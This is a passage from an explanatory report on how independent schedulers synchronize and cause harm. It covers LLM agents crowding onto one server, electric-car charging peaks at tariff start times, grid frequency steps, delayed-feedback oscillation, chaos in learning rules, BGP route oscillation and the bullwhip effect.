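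With a separate random identifier or random number for each agent, losses were between 0.041 and 0.051. When the four agents in a group shared an identifier, each still took part about a third of the time, but in about nine groups in ten all four made the same choice, and losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. Checking only how often each agent took part would not have revealed the problem. Different identifiers also failed if software created them in the same millisecond, because they began with the same digits. Those digits put them all in the lowest third, and over 90 per cent of agents took part.

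Instructing the models to choose at random and independently helped only partly. When a group's members shared an identifier, 61 per cent of Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's were still unanimous. A private number labelled as a random seed was much more reliable. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below one-third.

Separate operators could use this remedy without exchanging messages, since each can draw its own random numbers. But they need to know roughly how much capacity there is and how many others want it. The 0.22 in the server rule approximates two-ninths, which is B's capacity divided by the number of jobs, and an operator with a different count would use a different threshold. Independent draws also reduce r only to zero. Total demand is the same every time only if r is −1/(N − 1), so that one scheduler's choice of A makes the others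 less likely to choose it. This requires assigned roles, turn-taking or some other link between the draws.

### The same state in different words

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, changed how software described the same situation to all the agents, whereas private numbers change what each agent sees. They placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. It had no instruction to join or avoid the others.

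One description gave six numbers that summarised whether the other agents formed one, two or three broad groups. Two other descriptions gave a histogram with 24 bins, one labelling each bin by its centre and the other by its end points. The alignment score ranged from near 0, for agents spread evenly around the circle, to 1, for agents all in one place. With GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller of two step sizes and the same starting positions, the average final score was 0.999 for the numerical summary, 0.710 for the histogram labelled by centres and 0.382 for the one labelled by end points.

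Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. At the larger step size, both histograms aligned all six of its populations, while the summary aligned none. A developer who chose a description by testing it on one model could therefore get the reverse result after switching to another supplier's model. If the circle represented a day and the agents were timers for charging cars, alignment would mean every car charging at once.

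The summary leaves out detail that the histograms contain, so this reversal does not isolate the effect of wording. To isolate it, the researchers showed GPT each of 48 fixed states repeatedly. Switching between the two histograms, which contained the same data, shifted an average of 29 per cent of the probability from one action to another, compared with 9 per cent when the same description was repeated. Putting the six summary numbers in a table shifted about 15 per cent, and surrounding them with irrelevant text shifted about 41 per cent. The researchers did not test whether putting the same numbers in a table would be enough to align or scatter a whole population.

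### What the games leave out

Most real schedulers are not copies of one language model. Routing and dispatch programs usually calculate with numbers rather than interpret text, so the effects of a warning or a label do not directly apply to them. The variance formula still applies because it makes no assumption about how a scheduler decides. Real fleets also have different depots, orders and deadlines. This private information can lead them to make different choices, much as private numbers do. The server game deliberately removed such differences by giving every agent the same prompt, so in this respect it probably exaggerates the crowding.

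Buying software from different suppliers may help less than it seems. Ezaki and colleagues compared the answers that GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave to the same identifiers. For targets from one-fifth to one-third, the models agreed 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent if their choices had been independent. The comparison was exploratory, and they did not run groups that combined the models.

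The games also leave out most of the ways real systems handle crowding. The servers kept no queue, schedulers could not reserve a place, and prices did not rise with demand. When Ezaki and colleagues allowed one more round, A had time to process all nine jobs, so the schedulers lost nothing by all choosing it. The same was true when only six jobs remained. Crowding did the most harm when a deadline was close and more work was waiting than the favoured server could handle.

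All four studies come from one team, and the exact rates are unstable. Without the record of A's recovery, Luna chose A in 27 per cent of decisions in one batch and 52 per cent in another with the same prompt. The tendency to crowd onto A after seeing the record was far more consistent than the amount of work lost as a result.

### Why better information can fail to help the group

An agent deciding alone benefits from knowing which server works. If every agent knows, whether the group benefits depends on what the agents would have done otherwise. In the five-model comparison, the record raised Sol's average from 2.12 jobs to 6.00, because without it the agents had left server A almost unused. Luna's agents did worse with the record when A's capacity was only three. Without it, they were unsure about A, and about a third of them tried it. Their uncertainty spread them across the two servers,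 as private random choices could have done. The split happened to suit the servers well, and the group completed an average of 4.71 of a possible 5 jobs. With the record, nine in ten chose A and the average fell to 3.75.

The same thing can happen on the roads. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the tip, more agents followed it, and the average trip rose from 64 minutes with the tip alone to 80. They also simulated drivers without a language model, using a simple learning rule that favoured the road with the lower estimated time. These drivers split almost evenly between the two roads when they relied on their own experience. When they received the travel times for both roads, they switched from one to the other together, and the typical split was about 94 to 6.

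Information about other users can be as disruptive as information about the resource. In a version of the server game without failures, Ezaki and colleagues showed Luna's agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents began at A, which served six. The counts showed that B had been idle, so the ten rejected agents all moved there, although B could serve only two. The remaining eight then returned to A. Each move was sensible given the latest counts, but jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the agents could not see the counts and mostly tried A again.

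An operator that controls the message can sometimes get better results by sending it to only some of the users. In groups of 20 agents choosing between roads, who otherwise received yesterday's travel times, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65. The unwarned agents tended to choose the emptier road and the warned agents tended to avoid it, so the two errors partly cancelled. The average trip was 69 minutes when ten agents were warned and 95 minutes when all 20 were.

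## Electricity demand scheduled for the same moment

Households reach their highest electricity demand at different times, so grid companies build the cable serving a street to carry much less than its homes could draw in total. Planners measure this overlap with the *coincidence factor*, a group's highest combined demand divided by the sum of its members' separate highest demands. The factor is 1 if all members peak at the same moment.

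Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 car chargers of 7 kW each. With a coincidence factor of 0.3, they draw at most 0.3 × 700 = 210 kW together, and the grid company can choose a transformer for that load. If a cheap tariff begins at half past midnight and every charger starts then, they draw 700 kW, even though each one is working correctly and saving its owner money.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a rule from 1964 for how large a transformer must be:

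capacity = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ).

For each home i, q̄ᵢ is the average peak demand, σᵢ is how much demand varies, and Kᵢ is how closely the home's surges coincide with the group's. The planner chooses the safety margin λ. For ten similar homes, the variance formula for correlated choices gives K ≈ 0.32 if they surge independently and K = 1 if they all surge together, so surging together more than triples the second term. Electric cars also raise σ, because a home charger can draw 5 to 12 kW, while a home without one typically stays below 5 kW.

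### Charging when the cheap rate begins

Ordinary meter data show the effect of charging timers. Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, describes a spike in electricity demand in British homes at 00:30, when the Octopus Go tariff's nightly discount began, and a drop at 05:30, when it ended. Peninsula Clean Energy's *EV Managed Charging Pilot Final Report* describes a similar spike at midnight among Californian drivers on a tariff for electric cars.

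Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of how charging that responds to prices affects local grids. Only six used field experiments or meter data, and the other 38 were simulations. One of the six, by Brylle and colleagues, measured overloads in Denmark and found that about three-quarters came at night, when power was cheap and other demand was low.

A randomised experiment can show when drivers would have charged without the tariff, which meter data cannot. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues divided 202 electric cars in Alberta into three groups. Drivers in the tariff group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Drivers in the managed group earned the same rate for all home charging but let an app choose the times. A control group earned nothing per kilowatt-hour. Few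 streets had enough electric cars to strain a transformer, so the researchers grouped the cars into imaginary neighbourhoods of ten, added typical household demand to the cars' actual charging, and calculated how far each neighbourhood would have exceeded a capacity of 12 to 24 kW.

The tariff cut overload in the expensive hours by about 70 per cent and raised it in the cheap hours by 133 per cent. Because overloads had been larger in the expensive hours, these estimates imply that the daily total rose by only about 10 per cent, although Hirth's review lists it as more than doubling. Average maximum demand on a transformer was 24 per cent higher than in the control group with the tariff, and 17 per cent lower with managed charging. Drivers in the tariff group chose their own charging times, so the new peak came from many separate owners responding to one price rather than from rival companies'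 software.

Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, studied electric car charging at 96 British homes. The homes could have different electricity suppliers, but one *aggregator*, a firm that controls many customers' devices, scheduled all the cars. It scheduled each car for the cheap hours of the household's own tariff. The researchers used the recorded charging to simulate neighbourhoods of 120 and 205 homes. Once about 20 per cent of homes had an electric car, a new peak in demand formed around 1 a.m., and above 30 per cent it exceeded the evening peak. At its highest, it was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak. All twelve network configurations had the same 30 per cent threshold, but they all used charging data from the same 96 homes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

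### Thermostats with the same factory settings

Devices can also draw power at the same time without a price signal. Researchers at Cornell University studied smart thermostats in 2,200 New York homes and found that most owners kept the factory settings, according to Industrial News' *Smart thermostats*. Many homes are set cooler on winter nights, and the default schedule turns the heating up before dawn. Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022) reports widespread spikes in demand as a result, at a time when solar panels produce little.

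The evidence is stronger for the shared timing than for the strain on the grid. Max Zhang, one of the researchers, told Utility Dive that he was not describing a current problem, because few homes yet used electric heat pumps. Owners of one brand of thermostat, Ecobee, volunteered the data, which show how a fixed schedule from one manufacturer can coordinate thousands of separately owned homes, but not whether thermostats from competing manufacturers would be as closely synchronized.

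### Power stations that change output on the hour

Supply can also change all at once. Companies trade electricity in fixed blocks of time, and many power stations change output when a new block begins, while demand changes gradually. The mismatch shifts the grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, which rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply.

Suppose demand rises steadily by 6 GW an hour and power stations hold their output at each hour's average demand. Just before the hour ends, they produce 3 GW too little, then they step up by 6 GW and produce 3 GW too much. If output is set every quarter-hour instead, each step is 1.5 GW and the largest mismatch is 0.75 GW. Real power stations take time to change output, so the steps are less abrupt.

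On 1 October 2025, Europe's main day-ahead electricity market switched from hourly to quarter-hour blocks. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations*, compared the next three months with the same period in 2024. The grid's frequency spent 2.3 hours at least 0.075 hertz from its target, down from 5.7 hours. The number of hours containing at least one deviation larger than 0.075 hertz fell by a smaller proportion, from 458 to 288. Hourly swings shrank and quarter-hourly ones grew, as we would expect if the trading blocks caused them.

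A comparison over time cannot rule out other causes, and the frequency had improved by similar amounts between some earlier years. But in the three months before the switch, the frequency had spent almost eight hours outside the same limits, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the change. The frequency still dipped at 10 p.m., and Böttcher and colleagues suspect that wind turbines slow down then to meet night-time noise limits.

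These field measurements come from a grid with many separately owned power stations, which followed traded schedules rather than learning from each other. The deviations are usually harmless, but they leave the grid less able to absorb other disturbances, such as a fault or a group of data centres disconnecting. In January 2019, a deviation coincided with a technical error in the frequency control system, and about 1.5 GW of demand was cut off.

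Clocks can synchronise devices even when nobody is trading. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, found a much smaller frequency pattern that repeated every minute in nine grids around the world. They traced it to computer backup batteries, whose control software runs regular self-tests. At a German research campus, batteries in two buildings drew extra power just after each minute began. In a third building, with a battery from a different manufacturer, the timing of the extra demand drifted. The researchers do not rule out other contributors, and a smart oven they measured also drew power in a one-minute pattern.

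### Devices that restart together

Switching devices off to relieve the grid can create a *rebound peak* when they restart together. Air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, so only some of them run at any moment. If a grid company turns them all off for ten minutes, many rooms become too warm, and more units than usual need to run when the interruption ends. In a simulation in *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012), demand rose from 60 MW before such an interruption to more than 100 MW after it.

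The units can then keep switching on and off together for several cycles. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) describes a way for each unit to gradually desynchronize without communicating with the others or with a central controller, though it was tested only in simulation. All these units had fixed thermostat rules and responded to one command.

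A price can have a similar effect by holding back demand until a set hour. In a randomised Dutch trial by van Montfoort and colleagues, which Hirth includes among the six field studies, 600 households with car chargers faced a network fee for using more than 5 kW. In one version, the fee applied only from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. Households moved their car charging to after 2 a.m. without lowering their own peaks, and for clusters of ten homes the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the evening. A version that applied all day had no effect on the clusters.

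### Spreading the demand out

Random start times can reduce peak demand if they spread charging over a long enough period. Suppose each of the 100 cars needs an hour and a half at 7 kW, and the cheap period runs from 00:30 to 05:30. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises less abruptly, but all 100 are still charging together at 00:40. If the starts are spread evenly over three and a half hours, about 43 chargers run at once in the middle of the night and draw 300 kW. Everyone still gets the cheap rate, but some cars are not ready until 05:30.

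Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated a rural German network in winter, with electric cars and heat pumps in 30 per cent of homes. Without these devices, demand peaked at 37.9 per cent of the transformer's rating. With them, the peaks were:

| Scheduling method | Peak load, % of transformer rating |
|---|---|
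| All cars start at 6 p.m. | 137.6 |
| Cars start at random times | 78.5 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253.2 |
| Central controller minimises cost within the transformer's limit | 102.4 |
| Central controller minimises the peak | 37.9 |

The controller that minimised cost filled the cheap hours up to the limit and left the transformer slightly overloaded for 12.75 hours a week. Random starts caused no overload in these results, but they ignored prices, so owners would give up some savings. Hirth's summary of the study gives 112 per cent for random starts, so they may not prevent overload. The evidence is stronger that they do better than separate cost minimisation.

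Wu and colleagues simulated a South Australian network in which every home had an electric car and the same cheap rate began at 1 a.m. The shared start time overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat rate. Staggered tariffs, which give different customers different cheap periods, avoided the overloads, but customers with a later period would have to wait longer for cheap power.

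A supplier could also limit how many customers receive the same tariff. *Prosumer Synchronisation Risk* (2026) describes a simulation of Bern in which tariffs that varied over the day flattened demand when 30 or 70 per cent of customers had them. When everyone had a tariff with fixed cheap hours, a new peak formed as those hours began.

Trials with real drivers provide some of the evidence for capacity limits. From November 2024 to March 2025, the charging company Vattenfall and the grid company Enexis limited power at almost 800 public charging stations in the Netherlands. According to EVCandi's *dutch grid aware charging pilot reduces grid congestion*, preliminary results suggest that the limits could move at least half of the charging peak to later in the evening and night with limited impact on drivers. Enlit World reports that in a home-charging trial by Liander, another Dutch grid company,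 households on fixed electricity prices cut their use during the evening peak by an average of 68 per cent. Participants considered it important to be able to override the limit when they needed a full battery.

In the Alberta study, drivers overrode managed charging in only 44 of 5,743 home charging sessions, although they lost that day's reward when they did. But 20 of the 70 managed cars left the study, compared with 9 of 70 in the tariff group and 3 of 62 in the control group. Nine of the 20 left after password problems between the app and Tesla's system, so their departure does not necessarily mean that drivers disliked the scheme. The app controlled every car in each imaginary neighbourhood, so the study did not test coordination between competing companies.

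### Competing aggregators and changing prices

Two aggregators charging cars on the same transformer can overload it because neither knows the other's plans. Samende and colleagues propose that the grid company give each aggregator a share of the capacity and pay it to keep demand between 40 and 70 per cent of that share. The aggregators would not have to reveal their plans to each other. As Hirth describes them, none of the six field studies in his review tested competing aggregators on the same local grid, so we have little direct evidence of how much their separate schedules add to peak demand.

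Better scheduling software does not remove this problem if each company optimises only its own fleet. *AI in Charge* describes a large field experiment on a tariff that used AI to schedule car charging according to real-time wholesale prices. The tariff cut household demand in peak hours by 42 per cent. This is strong evidence that the software moved charging out of those hours, but it does not show whether neighbours' cars then charged at the same time.

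Prices that respond to demand may spread charging without a central controller. As more cars charge in a cheap hour, the wholesale price rises and other hours become more attractive. Hirth points out that 34 of the 38 simulations leave out this effect. He simulated 100 German homes, half of which had cars that charged when power was cheap and sold it back when it was expensive. With prices fixed in advance, the local peak rose by 260 per cent after allowing for the growth in total electricity use, and the coincidence factor rose from 0.30 to 0.66. When prices responded to charging across the country, the peak rose by 5 per cent with the same allowance, or by about a quarter without it.

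*The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument about home batteries. In Hirth's simulation of cars and home batteries together, 80 per cent of homes had one or the other. Peak demand rose by 305 per cent with fixed prices and by 11 per cent with responsive ones.

National prices are less effective when electric cars are concentrated in a few places. When Hirth kept half the local homes in the scheme but cut the national fleet to a quarter of its size, the peak rose by 78 per cent. A price also cannot adjust overnight if a supplier has already promised a cheap rate from 00:30. Hirth's result also depends on electricity suppliers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will respond and buying power accordingly. He notes anecdotal evidence that suppliers do not yet do this.

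## Oscillation and chaos from delayed or learned responses

A price that rises with demand can spread out charging, but a device can respond only to an already published price, and other devices may have already responded to it. Any scheduler that corrects an imbalance it measured earlier has the same problem. If the schedulers' combined correction is too large, it creates another imbalance.

Suppose two routes should carry equal traffic, and let d(t) be how many more vehicles the first carries than the second in round t. In each round, the schedulers between them move enough vehicles to remove a fraction g of the imbalance they see. With up-to-date counts,

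d(t + 1) = d(t) − g · d(t) = (1 − g) · d(t).

The imbalance dies away if 1 − g lies between −1 and 1, so g must be between 0 and 2. With counts that are one round old, the equation becomes

d(t + 1) = d(t) − g · d(t − 1).

To see whether this settles, try a solution that multiplies by the same number z every round. Substituting d(t) = zᵗ gives

z² − z + g = 0, so z = [1 ± √(1 − 4g)] / 2.

For g between 0 and ¼, both values of z are between 0 and 1, and the imbalance fades steadily. Above ¼ they are complex numbers, so the imbalance swings from one route to the other. The two values multiply to g and have the same size, so each has size √g, and the swings shrink only if g is below 1. If g is negative, the schedulers add to the busier route and the imbalance grows. The system therefore settles only if g is between 0 and 1, so a single round of delay halves the upper limit on g.

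### Four schedulers that pass every smaller test

Suppose several haulage firms use these two routes. Each runs its own dispatch program with a fixed rule, which is to correct 30 per cent of the imbalance in the latest count. Three firms together give g = 0.9 and four give g = 1.2. An imbalance of 100 vehicles appears in round 0, and the counts reach the firms one round late:

| Round | Three firms | Four firms |
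|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | −80 | −140 |
| 4 | −89 | −116 |
| 5 | −17 | 52 |
| 6 | 63 | 191 |
| 7 | 78 | 129 |
| 8 | 22 | −101 |
| 9 | −49 | −255 |

By round 2 the four firms have slightly overcorrected, but the latest count they have is still 100, so they correct by another 120. The swings grow by about 10 per cent a round with four firms, but shrink by about 5 per cent a round with three.

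An engineer who tested these programs alone, in pairs or in threes would see them settle every time. Removing any of the four firms would stop the growth, so nobody could single out one as the cause. With up-to-date counts, as many as six such firms would settle. Longer delays lower the limit on g. If the counts are two rounds old, g must stay below about 0.62, which allows two firms. If they are five rounds old, the limit is about 0.28, and even one firm would not settle.

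The swings can't grow forever, because the firms have a limited number of vehicles. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models learning agents that respond to delayed feedback from an institution. Above a critical delay, the agents oscillate within bounds. The paper attributes this instability to how strongly the agents react to old signals, and learning did not make it worse. This explanation fits the hauliers, whose swings occur even though their programs don't learn.

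Oscillation can also occur without delay. Computers sending data over the internet run congestion-control programs, which adjust their sending rate to signs of crowding. *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025) notes that earlier proofs that a family of these programs would settle assumed no feedback delay. But *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) finds that two widely used rule-based programs, BBR and CUBIC, can oscillate when they compete, even in a model without delay. Separate owners often run the competing computers, and faster feedback alone may not stop the oscillation.

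### Schedulers that learn

*Multiplicative weights* is a standard learning rule for choosing repeatedly among a few options. The scheduler gives each option a probability. After each round, it multiplies that probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the option's loss (a measure of how badly it performed), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Options with high losses become less likely, and the learning rate ε, between 0 and 1, determines how fast.

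Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied two separate learners choosing between two identical links. Each link costs half the number of learners using it. If both learners choose the first link with probability 0.6, its expected cost is 0.8, against 0.7 for the second. With a learning rate ε of 0.99995, one update lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.36 for both learners. Each correctly shifts toward the lower-cost link, but they overshoot an even split because both correct the same imbalance at once. From almost any shared starting probability, their probability of choosing the first link ends up alternating between about 0.14 and 0.86. Palaiopanos and colleagues also proved that when the links had different costs and the learning rate was even closer to 1, the update rule could produce cycles of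 every length, as well as chaos.

A small change to the rule, multiplying each probability by 1 − ε × cost, prevents this. In the example, this linear version takes both learners from 0.6 to almost exactly 0.5. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that it converges in every congestion game, even if the learners have different learning rates. The expected value of Rosenthal's score falls every round even though all the learners update at once. Reaching an equilibrium also requires each learner to start with some probability on every option, and the proof assumes that the rule's resting points are isolated.

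The linear rule has a practical drawback. To keep every multiplier positive, ε must be less than 1 divided by the highest possible cost, which may depend on how many other schedulers are running. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) raises a similar objection to another way of choosing learning rates, because it would require an independent agent to know the highest cost in the whole network.

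### Average flows and total cost

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, extended the analysis from two learners to a very large number, each a negligible part of the traffic. All use the exponential rule on two routes whose costs are proportional to their traffic. Let b be the first route's share at equilibrium and N the total traffic, with costs scaled so that the two rates of increase add up to 1. The first route's share x then changes according to

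x(t + 1) = x(t) / {x(t) + [1 − x(t)] · exp[a(x(t) − b)]}, where a = N · ln[1/(1 − ε)].

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − a · b(1 − b). This is the hauliers' equation without delay, with g = a · b(1 − b), so the traffic settles only if g is below 2. Halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the traffic at which instability starts, but doesn't eliminate the instability. If the learners used costs that were one round old, the delayed equation would apply near equilibrium and the limit on g would fall to 1.

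Above the limit, the traffic's behavior depends on b. If the equilibrium split is even, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle. If it is uneven, chaos becomes possible once a is large enough. In simulations with b = 0.7, increasing a moved the traffic from a steady split to a two-round cycle, then a four-round cycle, and finally an irregular pattern.

Over time, the average share on each route still converges to its equilibrium value, even when the traffic never settles. The total cost does not. Chotibut and colleagues showed that

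average total cost / lowest possible total cost = 1 + (variance of x) / [b(1 − b)].

With an even split and *a* = 11, the first route carries about 90 per cent of the traffic in one round and 10 per cent in the next. An operator looking only at the average would see a 50–50 split, even though the total cost is 64 per cent above the minimum. A driver who ignored the software and always took the same route would have a cost 39 per cent lower than the others. As *a* increases, the total cost approaches twice the minimum, even though the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

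These results assume that all users update at the same time, know the costs of both routes and keep a fixed learning rate while total traffic stays constant. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results to users who differ, to more than two routes and to costs that rise more steeply. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* cites a 2025 proof by Bielawski and colleagues that chaos can persist when groups of users learn at different rates from different starting points. The paper also gives an example in which gradient descent, another common learning method, produces chaos on two routes.

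The fixed learning rate matters more. If the rate shrinks over time and traffic stays constant, average performance eventually becomes nearly as good as always choosing the best single route. But Chotibut and colleagues argue that this can take impractically long when many users share the routes, because the highest possible delay is then very large. If the rate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, traffic that grows as fast as that square root can keep the system unstable forever. They also cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, where multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule.

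### Internet routes that keep changing

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information with neighbouring networks about which destinations they can reach, and each operator sets its own policy for choosing among the available routes. These policies are fixed rules and involve no learning.

Suppose networks A, B and C can each reach a destination directly, but each prefers to go through a neighbour (A through B, B through C, and C through A) when that neighbour is using its direct route. If all three start with direct routes, they all switch to their neighbours. None of the neighbours is then using its direct route, so all three switch back. Taking turns would not help, because no combination of choices satisfies all three policies. This is a deeper problem than the hauliers' overshooting, because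 the hauliers had a balance to reach. *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (2000) showed that separately chosen policies can make BGP oscillate persistently, even in very simple networks.

Engineers documented a related form in practice, where the routers belonged to one network but neighbouring networks supplied some of the preferences. McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002), in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition*, give an example that we can simplify to two routers, West and East, and three exits from the network:

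| Exit | Leads to | Distance from West | Distance from East |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Neighbour 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | Neighbour 2 | 4 | 5 |
| R | Neighbour 2, which prefers this exit to Q | 13 | 12 |

If two exits lead to the same neighbour, the router picks the one the neighbour prefers. Otherwise it picks the closer exit. So Q beats P on distance, P beats R on distance, and R beats Q because Neighbour 2 prefers R.

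West connects to P and Q, East connects to R, and each announces only its current best route to the other. West first picks Q and announces it. East compares Q with R, picks R and announces it. R rules out Q, so West now chooses between P and R, picks P and announces it. P is closer to East than R is, so East withdraws R. Without R, Q becomes West's best route again and the cycle restarts.

If both routers could see all three exits, R would rule out Q and both would settle on P. Giving every router that view requires connecting them all to each other, which is impractical in a large network. McPherson and colleagues recommend making the distance between groups of routers greater than the distances within each group. If the link between West and East counted as 10 instead of 1, East would stay with R and West with P. Ignoring the neighbours' preferences would also stop the cycle, but an operator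 may not be free to do that.

The evidence that persistent route oscillation happened in working networks is first-hand but limited. In *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, posted to a network operators' mailing list, McPherson (2002) said he knew of "more than a few" cases. Another operator suspected it was causing about 1,000 routing-table changes a minute, but found the pattern very hard to identify in the logs.

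In December 2025, under 5 per cent of the unstable address blocks accounted for half of all updates on IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems (Huston, 2026, *BGP Updates in 2025*). Huston thinks much of the instability probably comes from networks negotiating conflicting policies, but update counts alone cannot prove this. On the newer system, IPv6, the share of address blocks with daily updates jumped from about 10 to 20 per cent in early 2018 and stayed high until late 2022. Huston suspects an oscillation in one of the networks supplying his data. Such faults can go unnoticed for months because applications switch to IPv4 when an IPv6 connection fails.

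### What "chaos" predicts

Traffic that switches routes every round oscillates but isn't chaotic, because anyone who has seen two rounds can predict the next. Language-model commuters who nearly all changed roads every day were close to such a cycle. Chotibut and colleagues note that mathematicians don't agree on a single definition of chaos. Both sets of proofs use Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition, which requires an infinite set of starting points where the paths from any two points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again.

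Chaos in this sense is deterministic, so someone who knew the rule and the exact starting point could calculate every later round. In practice, the starting point has to be measured, and in many chaotic systems small errors grow quickly. If an error doubled every round, a 0.1 per cent error in the first route's share would exceed the whole range of possible shares after ten rounds. Forecasts for the next round or two could still be accurate, as could forecasts of the long-run average.

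A system can also be chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition even if almost every real starting point leads to a regular cycle, because the set of starting points the definition requires may be very small. A proof of chaos is therefore not enough to predict erratic traffic, and an operator also needs simulations or measurements of its own system.

The case for guarding against oscillation is much stronger than the case for expecting chaos. The evidence for chaos among learning schedulers comes from proofs and simulations. The documented route oscillation is a repeating cycle, which McPherson and colleagues describe as deterministic. Irregular traffic would not establish chaos, because changing demand, accidents and faults also make traffic irregular.

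### Damping and slower updates

The simplest remedy is *damping*, which means correcting less of the imbalance each time. If each of the four hauliers corrected 15 per cent instead of 30, g would be 0.6, the swings would shrink by about 23 per cent a round, and the traffic would settle sooner.

A firm that does not know how many others are present may choose a correction much smaller than it needs. A correction of 5 per cent is safe with up to 19 firms, but a firm using it alone would need 44 rounds to remove nine-tenths of an imbalance, compared with five rounds at 30 per cent. Shrinking the learning rate also slows the response. Chotibut and colleagues point out that learning almost stops when the rate is small enough, so a scheduler might barely respond when a road closes.

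Firms can also keep making the full correction but act less often. If each haulier acts only every second round, four of them take the imbalance from 100 to −20 in round 2 and to 4 in round 4, because the last count is still accurate when they act. The traffic still settles if some act in odd rounds and others in even ones, so they don't have to agree on which rounds to skip. However, a particular firm may take an extra round to respond to a new imbalance.

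Similarly, BGP routers commonly wait a random 27 to 30 seconds between updates and then send only the current state of each route. Huston thinks this is the most likely reason update rates stay so low. The timer limits how often a route can change, but it can't make conflicting policies compatible, so a route that never settles could still change about 3,000 times a day. The wait also delays useful changes, and routes take roughly 20 to 50 seconds on average to settle after an update. Operators sometimes discuss shortening the timer, which might help routes settle faster, but Huston expects it would also increase the number of updates.

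## Growing fluctuations along supply chains and lines of vehicles

The four hauliers' swings grew from one round to the next. In a chain, where each member responds mainly to the one before it, a disturbance can also grow from one member to the next, even if every member soon settles. In supply chains this is called the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer.

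The name "bullwhip effect" comes from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes how its executives examined orders for Pampers. Babies used nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and Procter & Gamble's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. Each of these separate companies placed its own orders.

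### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, start with a shop that restocks to the same level every period. Its supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing and the price never changes. This shop orders exactly what it sold in the previous period, so it causes no amplification. Dropping any one of these four conditions makes its orders vary more than its sales.

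If each order has a cost, shops order in batches. Suppose 20 shops each sell 10 crates a day and order once in a five-day week. If they all order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for 1,000 crates that day and none for the rest of the week. If four different shops order each day, it receives orders for 200 crates every day. Shared habits make it common for orders to coincide. Lee and colleagues describe factories whose planning systems all run monthly and issue orders at almost the same time, so that some manufacturers receive over 70 per cent of a month's orders in the last week.

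If the price changes, buyers stock up when it is low and then order little or nothing until they have sold most of the surplus. The other two causes are the fear of a shortage and forecasts that change with recent sales.

### How forecasts enlarge a change in sales

Suppose a shop aims to have enough stock, on hand or on order, to cover demand over its *lead time* of L periods, the time an order takes to arrive. It forecasts demand by averaging sales over the last p periods. When sales rise, it has to replace what it sold and also raise its target stock. Its order is therefore

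(1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p periods earlier,

because the older figure has just dropped out of the average. If sales in different periods are independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance of orders / variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 10, the ratio is 1.48. If the shop sells 110 crates in one period instead of its usual 100, it orders 112, and ten periods later it orders 98. The formula 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p² gives a lower bound, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues prove in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a companion to their article *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). Orders can vary more if the shop also adjusts its safety stock as its estimate of uncertainty changes. The proof assumes that shops can return surplus stock free of charge, which is unrealistic, but the team's simulations suggest that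 this matters little.

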